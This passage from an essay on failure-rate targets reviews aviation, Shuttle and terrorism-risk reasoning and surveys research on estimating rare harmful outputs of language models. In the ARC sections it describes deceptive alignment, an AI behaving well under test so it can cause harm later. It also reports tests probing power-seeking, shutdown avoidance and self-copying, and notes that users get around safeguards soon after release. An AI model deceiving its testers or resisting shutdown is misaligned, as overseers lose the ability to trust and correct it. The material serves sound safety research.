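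The 99% is now a degree of belief in a no-failure claim about one program, rather than a failure rate. Anthropic's "very unlikely" for unknown pervasive misalignment is also a degree of belief about a single object. If the no-failure claim is false, every copy of the program has the same fault, so the remaining 1% is a common-cause risk rather than a small risk spread across the fleet.

Certifiers who have to justify the probability must again refer to a population. Rushby and colleagues propose asking them how many out of 100 systems that passed the same checks would ever fail because of the kind of error those checks address. This makes the probability a rate over programs instead of flights. Such a rate is easier to defend for aviation software, which has a long record, than for a new type of AI system.

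The approach may not work for AI. Salako and Zhao write that developers cannot expect self-driving software to be fault-free because it relies on imperfect machine learning. The argument requires only the absence of catastrophic faults, so it could still apply to an AI system that makes many harmless mistakes. But someone would need reason to believe that none of the system's mistakes could be catastrophic. For aircraft software, that reason comes from detailed requirements and checks that the code meets them. Neither exists in the same form for behaviour that a model learns from data.

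### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle provides a rare check on such estimates. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, in which the shuttle broke apart and its crew died. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

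The programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, Challenger and Columbia. The chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million if the managers had been right, and about 39% if the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight. The record is compatible with an average risk between about 1 in 550 and 1 in 19, which rules out the managers' estimate but does not show that the engineers' figure was exact.

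Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, and the 24 successful flights before it were very weak evidence for the managers' view. NASA had a 79% chance of completing those 24 flights safely if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and an almost 100% chance if it was 1 in 100,000.

Better evidence came from other rockets and from near failures. About 1 in 24 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had also eroded the booster seals, which the design did not allow for. Managers were reassured because those flights returned safely, but Feynman argued that the erosion was a warning. Evidence can thus refute an unverifiable target, because a system that falls far short of it will often show signs of trouble long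 before anyone could confirm success.

The shuttle's risk changed over time, so two losses in 135 flights is an average over different risks. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, estimated that NASA eventually reduced the risk by almost a factor of ten. The risk fell little during the first 25 flights, and fell substantially only after major events such as the two accidents had revealed its main causes. This is a discouraging precedent for any technology whose first serious accident could be irreversible.

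### An obstacle of degree

For a stable system in a stable setting, confirming a very small failure rate is harder than confirming a larger one only because it takes more tests. The required number of failure-free tests is inversely proportional to the limit, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 needs 3,000 tests and a limit of 1 in a million needs 3 million. The same arithmetic applies when a fairness auditor finds no errors among 100 members of a small group, since the group's error rate could still be 3%.

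In their later paper, Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who cite the original as showing a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate. They say the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and that cheaper computing has made much longer simulated tests possible. Doubts about whether the simulation and the checking procedure are trustworthy then matter more.

Designers can also split a target across components so that no single component needs an unverifiable failure rate. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system at Sizewell B had to fail on no more than one demand in ten million. Salako and Zhao give separate targets of 1 in 1,000 for its software-based primary part and 1 in 10,000 for its hardwired backup, which multiply to one in ten million. Tests could support each target, but multiplying them is valid only if the two parts fail independently.

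Navaie's complaint that AI alignment lacks base rates therefore establishes a difference in kind only where more testing could not supply them. This is true in the case already mentioned, where the only informative trial is the catastrophe itself. It may also be true when an opponent chooses the inputs, because the tests may then not represent the cases that matter.

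## Estimating rare harmful outputs of language models

A language model that handles a million requests a day and fails on each with probability one in a million fails once a day on average. By the same arithmetic as before, the chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures but approximates the chance of at least one failure by multiplying the failure probability by the number of requests, which gives 1. That product is the expected number of failures, and it approximates the chance of at least one well only when it is far below 1. With a billion requests a day, the model would fail about 1,000 times daily.

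A company that tried 1,000 requests before release would have a 99.9% chance of seeing no failure, and would have run far fewer tests than the $3/n$ rule requires. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each test than whether the model passed. Their methods show how far failure rates can already be used in AI safety, and what assumptions about the inputs this requires.

### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

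Jones and colleagues use a query's elicitation probability, the probability that a randomly drawn answer to it shows a particular behaviour, such as giving usable instructions for making a dangerous chemical. This is the $p(x)$ of the earlier table for one kind of failure. Repeated sampling can distinguish a query that the model refuses 99 times in 100 from one that it always refuses, but the two usually look the same if a tester tries each only once.

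They forecast three quantities for a deployment in which users send $n$ queries, $x_1$ to $x_n$, from an operating distribution $D$.

| Quantity | Formula | Closest kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | $\max_{i \le n}\, p(x_i)$ | Per-input bound, but only for the $n$ queries |
| Behaviour frequency | $P_{x \sim D}\big(p(x) > \tau\big)$ | Average-case claim about how common risky queries are |
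| Aggregate risk | $1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-p(x_i)\big)$ | Average-case claim about failures |

Aggregate risk is the 63% calculation with a separate probability for each query. Its average over possible draws of $n$ queries from $D$ is $1-(1-\bar p)^n$, where $\bar p$ is the average elicitation probability over $D$. Limiting this average is therefore equivalent to limiting $\bar p$, which is an average-case claim. Behaviour frequency is also an average over $D$, but it counts queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold $\tau$. Worst-query risk resembles a per-input bound, but it covers only the queries that are sent. None of these three quantities supports a no-failure claim. A developer could get a worst-group claim by forecasting the average separately for each group of queries.

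The distinction affects what a developer can do. If every query has an elicitation probability of one in a million, a million queries have an aggregate risk of 63%, although the worst-query risk is tiny. If instead one query in a million always fails and the rest never do, the average aggregate risk is the same, but the developer could find the bad query and block it.

Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast beyond their test set. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability exceeded by only one query in $n$. They use $Q(n)$ as the forecast of worst-query risk among $n$ queries and calculate it in four steps.

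1. Give each test query the score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with its elicitation probability.
2. Assume that the highest scores thin out in a regular way, so that $\ln P(\psi > s) = -as + b$.
3. Fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set.
4. Set the share of queries above the score to $1/n$ and solve, which gives

$$-\ln Q(n) = e^{-b/a}\, n^{-1/a}.$$

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. Then $-\ln Q$ falls by a third each time $n$ grows tenfold, so one query in 10,000 should exceed about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%. If the pattern continued, about one query in 2.4 billion would produce the behaviour more than half the time. Under this formula, $Q(n)$ approaches 100% as $n$ grows, so no per-input limit below 100% would hold for every query.

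In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

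The forecasts' average error was less impressive, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a typical factor of at least 3,000. These misses seem to involve mostly tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. They still matter because a reliability target for a catastrophe would also be a tiny probability.

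Forecasts of the other two quantities were also more accurate than the simpler method's. For behaviour frequency, they were off by a factor of about 6 to 7 on average, compared with 2,000 or more for the simpler method. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful information, because a computer can calculate that in a single pass. Since a model can give the same information in many other ways, Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled at least 100 answers to each query and searched them for a keyword that indicated the harmful information. In three-quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the probability for the riskiest query would exceed 50%.

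They also tested the method on misaligned behaviour that no attacker was trying to cause. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an AI assistant and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. A developer would most need a forecast when no instructions in the test set had pushed that probability above 50%. In those cases, the average error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

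All these results assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. The forecasts also assume that the riskiest queries lie at the end of a continuous range. In the earlier example, one request in a million had a failure probability of 0.9, and a random test of 1,000 requests would have a 99.9% chance of missing it. If the other requests were all safe, no one could infer from their scores that it existed.

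### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues measured elicitation probabilities directly. They used 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether models refuse such requests, and added no tricks to get around refusals. They first took each model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most likely next word or word fragment. They then sampled 10,000 random answers to each query and had another model judge which were harmful.

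| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with a harmful answer among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe with one answer per query, but their failure rates differ by ten percentage points with 10,000 answers per query. The judge's mistakes may account for some of the increase in failures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63% of queries. The low failure rate for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge makes fewer mistakes than that, at least on that model's answers.

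Sampling 10,000 answers to every query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, in which harm is common, and then correct for how much more likely that version was to give each answer. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to query $x$, and $q(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the unsafe version. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

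$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,h(y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i).$$

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the unsafe version gives it half the time. A tester who draws 500 answers from the original has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer. In 500 answers from the unsafe version, the tester sees it about 250 times. The tester counts each of these as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, of a harmful answer, so the average over the 500 answers is about 1 in 10,000, which is the original model's correct rate.

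To make the unsafe version, the researchers compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples and add the difference to its activity while it answers. To keep the two versions similar, they then blend the unsafe version's word probabilities with the original's, or let the original finish the answer. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for flattery and for made-up facts in response to innocent but leading questions, and it reduced the number of samples needed most where the bad answers were rarest.

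The formula is correct on average provided the unsafe version can give every answer that the original can. But a particular estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the original gives a second harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, but the unsafe version gives it only once in a million. Nearly every test of 500 answers would miss it and give an estimate of half the true risk. About one test in 2,000 would include it and give an estimate of around 20%. A developer therefore needs an unsafe version that fails in the same ways as the original, which is hard to confirm for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

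Ordinary sampling also cannot check the smallest estimates. The benchmark used 10,000 answers per query, and Angell and colleagues left out queries that produced no harmful answers. One of their estimates for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion. Even 10,000 harmless answers would support an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000, so anyone who trusts the smaller figure has to rely on the estimation method.

They also found that innocent rewording can shift the risk by several orders of magnitude. They asked Grok-3 to reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or trying to defeat the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million. For the riskiest of the 25 rewordings, it was 28%. A bound on one wording of a question therefore gives little assurance about other wordings, and a useful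 per-input bound would have to cover all of them.

Such differences can be measured across a distribution of queries. If a share $F(\tau)$ of queries has an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries has an elicitation probability above $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of the reworded queries and predicted this chance accurately for the other 70%. The test was fairly easy, because a random split puts rewordings of nearly every original question in both parts. Real users would also ask questions unlike any in the test set.

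### Estimates from a network's structure

Sampling cannot find a failure that neither the original model nor an unsafe version of it produces during testing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate the probability of such a failure from the network's structure, without finding an input that causes it. ARC described this plan in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024).

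One reason for the plan is deceptive alignment, in which a harmful AI behaves well during tests so that it can cause harm later. Such a system would probably mistake an occasional test for a real opportunity to cause harm. If it did so once in a trillion tests, testers would almost certainly never see it, but its probability of behaving harmfully in a test would still be higher than an honest system's. ARC's estimate of that probability only needs to be accurate enough to distinguish the two systems.

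ARC's example is an AI engineering assistant with a detector that flags a suggestion as catastrophic if its internal representation is too large in 20 particular directions at once. Suppose an analyst finds a feature inside the network that makes the representation too large in each direction, and each feature is active on 1 input in 100. The estimated probability of a catastrophic suggestion is then

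$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40}.$$

If each of 20 features is active with probability 1 in 100, multiplying these probabilities gives a $10^{-40}$ chance that all 20 are active at once, which is too small to measure by sampling. But the multiplication assumes that the features are independent. If one cause activates all 20 together, the probability is 1 in 100, which is $10^{38}$ times higher.

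ARC itself gives an example of how this assumption can fail. A network calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, calculates the same function again in the next layer, and checks whether the two results agree, which they always do. An estimator that models one layer at a time doesn't retain how the first result depends on the input, so it treats the two results as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. ARC considered this layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed for this and other reasons, and presented it mainly as an illustration.

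In 2024 ARC also acknowledged that its methods had not beaten importance sampling. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for estimating how often a model would choose a particular next word. They used three small language models and eight artificial kinds of input. They picked words with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured with about 4 billion runs per model and kind of input. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling, which here searched for inputs that would produce the rare word, did best. ARC's method, which extrapolated from the model's internal activity, came second, and both beat ordinary sampling.

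The comparison may have flattered importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that it often finds no suitable input for the rarest words and so returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know in practice. Parulekar and Liu introduced a score that can handle zeros and a new method that breaks a rare event into stages:

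$$P(\text{event}) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \cdots \times P(A_K \mid A_{K-1}).$$

Each stage is a step closer to the event, and the method estimates how often cases that reach one stage go on to the next. If one in ten cases goes on at each of six stages, the event has a probability of one in a million. Unlike ARC's product of 20 features, this product does not assume independence, because each factor is the probability of reaching a stage given that the previous one was reached. However, the cases come from a simplified model of the network's internal activity, which may differ from the actual activity.

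The new method often beat ARC's extrapolation method when Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. ARC's method tends to overestimate, so it did better when they penalised underestimates heavily. A company checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that bias, so the choice of method depends partly on which mistake would do more harm.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved to simpler networks. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton, describes the conjecture that now guides the work. It holds that an algorithm using a network's structure can estimate any quantity that random sampling can, at least as well. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation the algorithm uses may be as large as the network and no easier for a person to understand, because it is meant for an algorithm to use.

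In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues reported the first clear success in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied simple networks with random weights and random inputs. Their methods start with the distribution of the inputs and approximate how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. They prove that, for networks of a fixed depth, their best method needs less computation than sampling once the layers are wide enough.

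The method's advantage was greatest for rare events. It estimated probabilities of roughly 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs. That many ordinary runs would have only about a 1% chance of producing such an event even once. This is progress on the weakness ARC admitted in 2024, but the comparison counts arithmetic operations, and the current program often takes longer to run than sampling.

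The result does not yet apply to trained models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that the method starts from bell-shaped distributions of activity and tracks the simplest departures from them. Training can make more complicated departures important, and ARC does not yet have a way to tell which ones matter. Wu and colleagues' method also requires a mathematical description of the inputs, but users' requests to a chatbot are available only as examples.

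A poor choice of input distribution could also lead even a perfect estimator to underestimate the real risk. If a deceptive system misbehaves only on an input that testers cannot construct, a distribution based on their tests may give that input no weight. ARC suggests widening the distribution with random noise, or treating a team of testers as a random process and estimating its chance of ever finding a failure, but accepts that neither would catch every case.

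The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work is good evidence for the objection's first premise. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) proposes training a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small. ARC proposes this even though it defines catastrophic behaviour as behaviour that "must never occur in the real world", which sounds like a demand for a no-failure claim. At least one group that worries about deceptive AI therefore sees no conflict between wanting a catastrophe never to happen and using a failure probability as its working target.

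### Certified bounds over conversations

An estimate can be wrong by an unknown amount, so some researchers calculate bounds instead. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) present C3LLM, a method for bounding the probability that a model gives a dangerous reply at some point in a conversation. They argue that a tester could find a dangerous reply from any model because there are so many possible conversations. Finding one would therefore not help to compare models, so they measure how common conversations with dangerous replies are.

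For each of 68 scenarios involving chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime, the researchers collected 100 related queries and linked those with similar meanings. They then defined four ways of drawing a random conversation from these queries. One picks queries independently and sometimes adds text designed to get around the model's safeguards. Two follow links between similar queries. The fourth tends to move closer to the harmful goal after the model answers and further away after it refuses.

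They drew 50 conversations for each scenario and method, had another model judge the replies, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the probability of a dangerous one. With the first way of drawing conversations, the typical interval for DeepSeek-R1 in the cybercrime scenarios was 72% to 94%. For Amazon's Nova Premier it was 0% to 7%. That is the best result the test allows, because a model with no dangerous replies in 50 conversations gets an upper limit of

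$$1-0.025^{1/50} \approx 7.1\%.$$

Reducing that limit to one in a million would take about 3.7 million clean conversations per scenario. C3LLM can therefore show that a model is unsafe much more easily than it can show that one meets a strict reliability target.

The bounds assume that conversations are drawn independently from the stated distribution, and they depend heavily on which distribution is chosen. For Claude Sonnet 4 in the cybercrime scenarios, the typical interval was 3% to 21% when queries were picked independently and 20% to 47% when they were chosen based on the model's replies. Both can be correct, since they describe the same model's failure rate under different distributions. A rule for reacting to the model still defines a distribution, so a failure rate can still be defined when queries adapt to its replies. But a real attacker could follow a different rule, or invent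 one after studying the defences.

The intervals also cover only the probability of dangerous text. To calculate expected harm, a company would still need the probability that somebody asks, succeeds in using the answer and causes damage. The method could support a worst-group claim if each scenario were treated as a group, but 95% confidence in each of the 68 intervals would not give 95% confidence in all of them at once.

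*BEAVER* (2025) combines a stronger claim about single prompts with a statistical claim about many. For each prompt, it calculates bounds that hold regardless of which answers are sampled. It then tests 300 random prompts to bound the share of risky prompts in a distribution. If none of the 300 were risky, the $3/n$ rule would give an upper bound of about 1%. The guarantee for each tested prompt would still hold if people used the model differently, but the 1% bound might not.

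### Bounds for each action

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose checking each action just before an AI takes it. They assume that one of several theories of how the world works is true, and they update the probability of each theory as evidence arrives. Averaging the theories' predictions of harm could be dangerous if the other theories outweigh the true one, so they use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

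Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and predict that an action will cause harm with probabilities of 0.1%, 2% and 50%. The average risk is about 0.8%, so a rule that allows risks up to 1% would permit the action. A guardrail that applies the same limit to the highest risk predicted by any plausible theory would block it. That risk is 2% if only the first two theories count as plausible, and 50% if the third does too.

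Bengio and colleagues define plausibility with a number $\alpha$. A theory is plausible if it holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories. Let $\Theta_\alpha$ be the set of plausible theories, $\theta^*$ the true one and $x$ the situation and proposed action. They prove that

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \theta^*) \le \max_{\theta \in \Theta_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \theta)$$

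holds at every time and for every $x$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the probability that the true theory had at the start.

This is close to a per-input bound, although it may fail with probability up to $\delta$. It does not require independent observations or a stable distribution of situations. A simpler version of the result does assume independent observations from one fixed distribution, and it holds only after enough observations, with no general figure for how many that is.

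Dropping the stable distribution requires assuming that the true theory is on the list from the start. Choosing $\alpha$ safely also requires knowing a lower limit on that theory's initial probability. If that probability is one in a million and $\delta$ is 1%, $\alpha$ must be below one in 100 million. Almost any theory that the evidence has not ruled out would then count as plausible, and many harmless actions would look too risky.

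In the experiment, a simulated agent made up to 25 choices among ten options, and if the reward from a choice was too high, an explosion killed the agent and ended the game. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked nearly everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a large $\alpha$, it blocked few actions and the agent died often. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged the theories. Bengio and colleagues list further unsolved problems, including how to calculate the probabilities for realistic theories and how to stop an AI from exploiting errors in the calculation.

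Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't stop risk from accumulating across actions. Even with a guardrail based on the true theory, the agent often died in an explosion when the guardrail allowed choices with a risk of up to 10%. If every choice carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 choices would be 93%.

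## Adaptive adversaries and failure rates

A system's failure rate depends on the distribution of inputs it receives, and someone who wants the system to fail can concentrate on inputs that are rare in ordinary use. According to the reply to the objection, tools built on rates therefore stop working once an adaptive adversary is involved. Aviation gives this some support, because the FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that engineers must consider under its one-in-a-billion limit. But counterterrorism analysts and cryptographers do calculate probabilities when facing adversaries, and some of their methods are sounder than others.

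### One failing input in a million

Suppose a system accepts a million different inputs and always fails on one of them. If all inputs are equally common, its failure rate is one in a million. But the chance that a particular person makes it fail depends on what that person does and knows.

| Person | Chance of causing a failure |
|---|---|
| A user who sends one random request | 1 in a million |
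| An attacker who sends a million random requests | 63% |
| An attacker who knows the failing input and sends it once | 100% |

The failure rate correctly predicts what happens to the user and to the attacker who guesses. It also suggests a defence against guessing, since limiting each person to 1,000 requests would cut the 63% to about 0.1%. But neither the rate nor the limit helps against the attacker who knows the input.

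Partial knowledge also helps an attacker. Each yes-or-no fact that rules out half the remaining inputs doubles the chance that the next guess will work, so 20 such facts are enough to identify the failing input. Ten of them help about as much as sending a thousand times as many requests.

Attackers can also share what they find. If 1,000 people each send 1,000 random requests, the chance that at least one of them hits the failing input is again 63%, and that person can publish it. The measured rate of one in a million may have been accurate until then, but it is a poor guide to the following week's rate. The Alignment Research Center notes that people often defeat AI systems' safeguards shortly after release, and that users may search for failures with more resources than the developer's testers had. If each further failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, and users search for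 a million times as long as the testers did, they will find about 20 failures that the testers missed.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts have argued about this problem since well before the current debate over AI. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk that terrorists would release each of 28 biological agents. It used probabilistic risk assessment, the method borrowed from nuclear engineering. Experts estimated the probability of each decision a terrorist might make, much as they would estimate the probability that a pump fails. A common formula in this field is

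$$\text{Risk} = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attack}) \times \text{consequences},$$

which is a calculation of expected harm.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment in 2008 and told the department not to use it. Some of the problems were mathematical mistakes. The council's more basic complaint was that terrorists choose what to do after looking at the defences, so the probability of an attack should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It also rejected the department's calculation for repeated attacks, because it thought a first attack would change every assumption in the model. Even many past attacks would then be poor evidence about the next one.

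The council said that probability theory suited the task and that the department needed no alternative. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the same review, proposes models that keep probabilities for chance events but treat a terrorist's actions as deliberate choices. In one of them, the department first invests in defences, the attacker observes them and picks the most damaging attack, and the department then uses what it has bought to limit the damage. The council calls this model very conservative because the defender must prepare for the worst attack that the terrorists can afford.

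Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defend the original approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argue that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorism and engineering in this respect. An analyst can estimate the chance of an attack given today's defences and intelligence, then update the estimate when the defences change.

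They also point out that intelligence agencies will make such judgements anyway, and that words are a worse way to express them than numbers. A 1951 US estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department understood much lower odds. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. Anthropic's "very unlikely" could be misunderstood in the same way.

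Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered that an estimate can change the thing it estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work, and chooses the middle one. Any ranking the experts produce will therefore be wrong. A less confident attacker might instead copy whatever the experts think most likely to succeed, in which case any ranking, even a random one, will prove correct.

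Keeping the estimates secret would solve that problem, but Brown and Cox give another example in which nothing leaks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or from each to 200,000. An analyst who looks only at the initial chances will predict attack B and recommend spending everything on it. But the attacker may be able to find out whether an attack would succeed before choosing. Brown and Cox's assumptions imply the following expected deaths if the attacker chooses A when both would succeed.

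| What the attacker can find out | Defend only against B | Defend partly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would succeed | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The analyst's recommendation is right only if the attacker cannot learn anything useful. Brown and Cox therefore recommend robust optimisation: listing the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the defence whose highest expected loss across them is lowest. In this example, that is the partial defence against both attacks. This method applies minimax to expected harm, and every number in the table is still an average.

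They also say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both attacks, since an attacker who learns that both would fail will call them off. This seems to be a slip, because although attacks become rarer, the chance of a successful one is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker can find out nothing.

Historical success rates can mislead a defender as well. Brown and Cox invent a record of past attacks by elite and ordinary attackers.

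| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both kinds of attacker succeed more often with attack B, but a defender who sees only the totals will think attack A is more dangerous and guard against it. A looks more dangerous only because the elite attackers mostly chose it. If everyone switched to B and each kind of attacker kept its success rate, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%. Fairness auditors face the same problem when overall error rates hide differences between groups. Here, the defender's actions change the mix of groups.

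In a letter, Ezell and a co-author objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot take account of facts that terrorists know and analysts don't. This is the strongest point in the exchange, because revising an estimate whenever the defences change does not help if the important change is in the attacker's knowledge and the defender doesn't see it. Ezell and colleagues partly concede this when they call it "next to impossible" to determine whether terrorists know about a particular defence. But Brown and Cox don't reject probabilities either. They say that the usefulness of probabilistic risk assessment "depends on how it is done", and they use expected values throughout their own examples.

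### Simulating the attacker

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) takes an intermediate approach that combines statistical risk analysis with game theory. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes the method, which works roughly as follows for a single attacker.

1. The defender writes down the attacker's decision as the attacker would see it, with the available attacks, what each outcome is worth to the attacker and how likely the attacker thinks each outcome is.
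2. The defender puts a probability distribution on everything in that description that is uncertain.
3. A computer draws many possible attackers from these distributions and works out the best attack for each.
4. The share of simulated attackers who choose an attack becomes its probability, and the defender picks the defence with the best expected result.

The attack probability is now an output, as the National Research Council wanted, and the defender still gets a single figure for each attack, as Ezell and colleagues wanted. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) explains why neither of the methods behind this approach was enough by itself. Conventional risk analysis cannot represent an opponent's strategic thinking, and game theory usually assumes that the players know a great deal about each other's beliefs. Banks and colleagues add that game theory tends to recommend expensive protection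 against the most damaging attack, although "often opponents are not so ruthless or so calculating".

The simulation is only as accurate as its model of the attackers, and Banks and colleagues say that the distribution over attacks is the hardest part to obtain. A defender can include uncertainty about the attacker's money, aims and style of reasoning. But if the real attacker has noticed a weakness that none of the simulated attackers can exploit, the method will give that attack too low a probability, so Brown and Cox's objection still applies.

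### Guarding two sites

A small game shows what a defender can achieve without predicting the attacker's choice. An attack on an unguarded site would cost $10 million at the first site and $6 million at the second. The defender has one guard, who stops any attack on the site where they are posted.

Suppose an analyst assumes that the attacker is equally likely to choose either site. The expected loss is then $3 million (half of $6 million) with the guard at the first site and $5 million with the guard at the second, so the analyst posts the guard at the first. An attacker who notices this goes to the second site, and the loss is $6 million, twice the forecast.

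The defender can do better by choosing at random. Let $q$ be the probability of guarding the first site. An attack on the first site costs $10(1-q)$ on average, and an attack on the second costs $6q$. These are equal when

$$10(1-q) = 6q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 0.625,$$

and the expected loss is then $3.75 million whichever site the attacker chooses. The attacker may know the figure of 0.625, and may be clever, foolish or indifferent to money, without raising the expected loss above that cap.

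No other policy has a lower cap. If the attacker chooses the first site with probability 0.375, the expected loss is $3.75 million wherever the guard stands, so the defender cannot hope to guarantee less. In general, let $L(q,r)$ be the expected loss when the defender uses probabilities $q$ and the attacker uses probabilities $r$. The minimax theorem states that

$$\min_q \max_r L(q,r) = \max_r \min_q L(q,r)$$

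for any game in which two players each have a finite number of options and one player's loss is the other's gain. John von Neumann published the proof in 1928, and *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) notes that people often call him the founder of game theory because of it. The game between a learner and a regulator that produces a minimax-fair model relies on the same result.

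The most important assumption behind the cap is that the attacker cannot see where the guard is before attacking. An attacker who can see will always choose the other site. The expected loss is then

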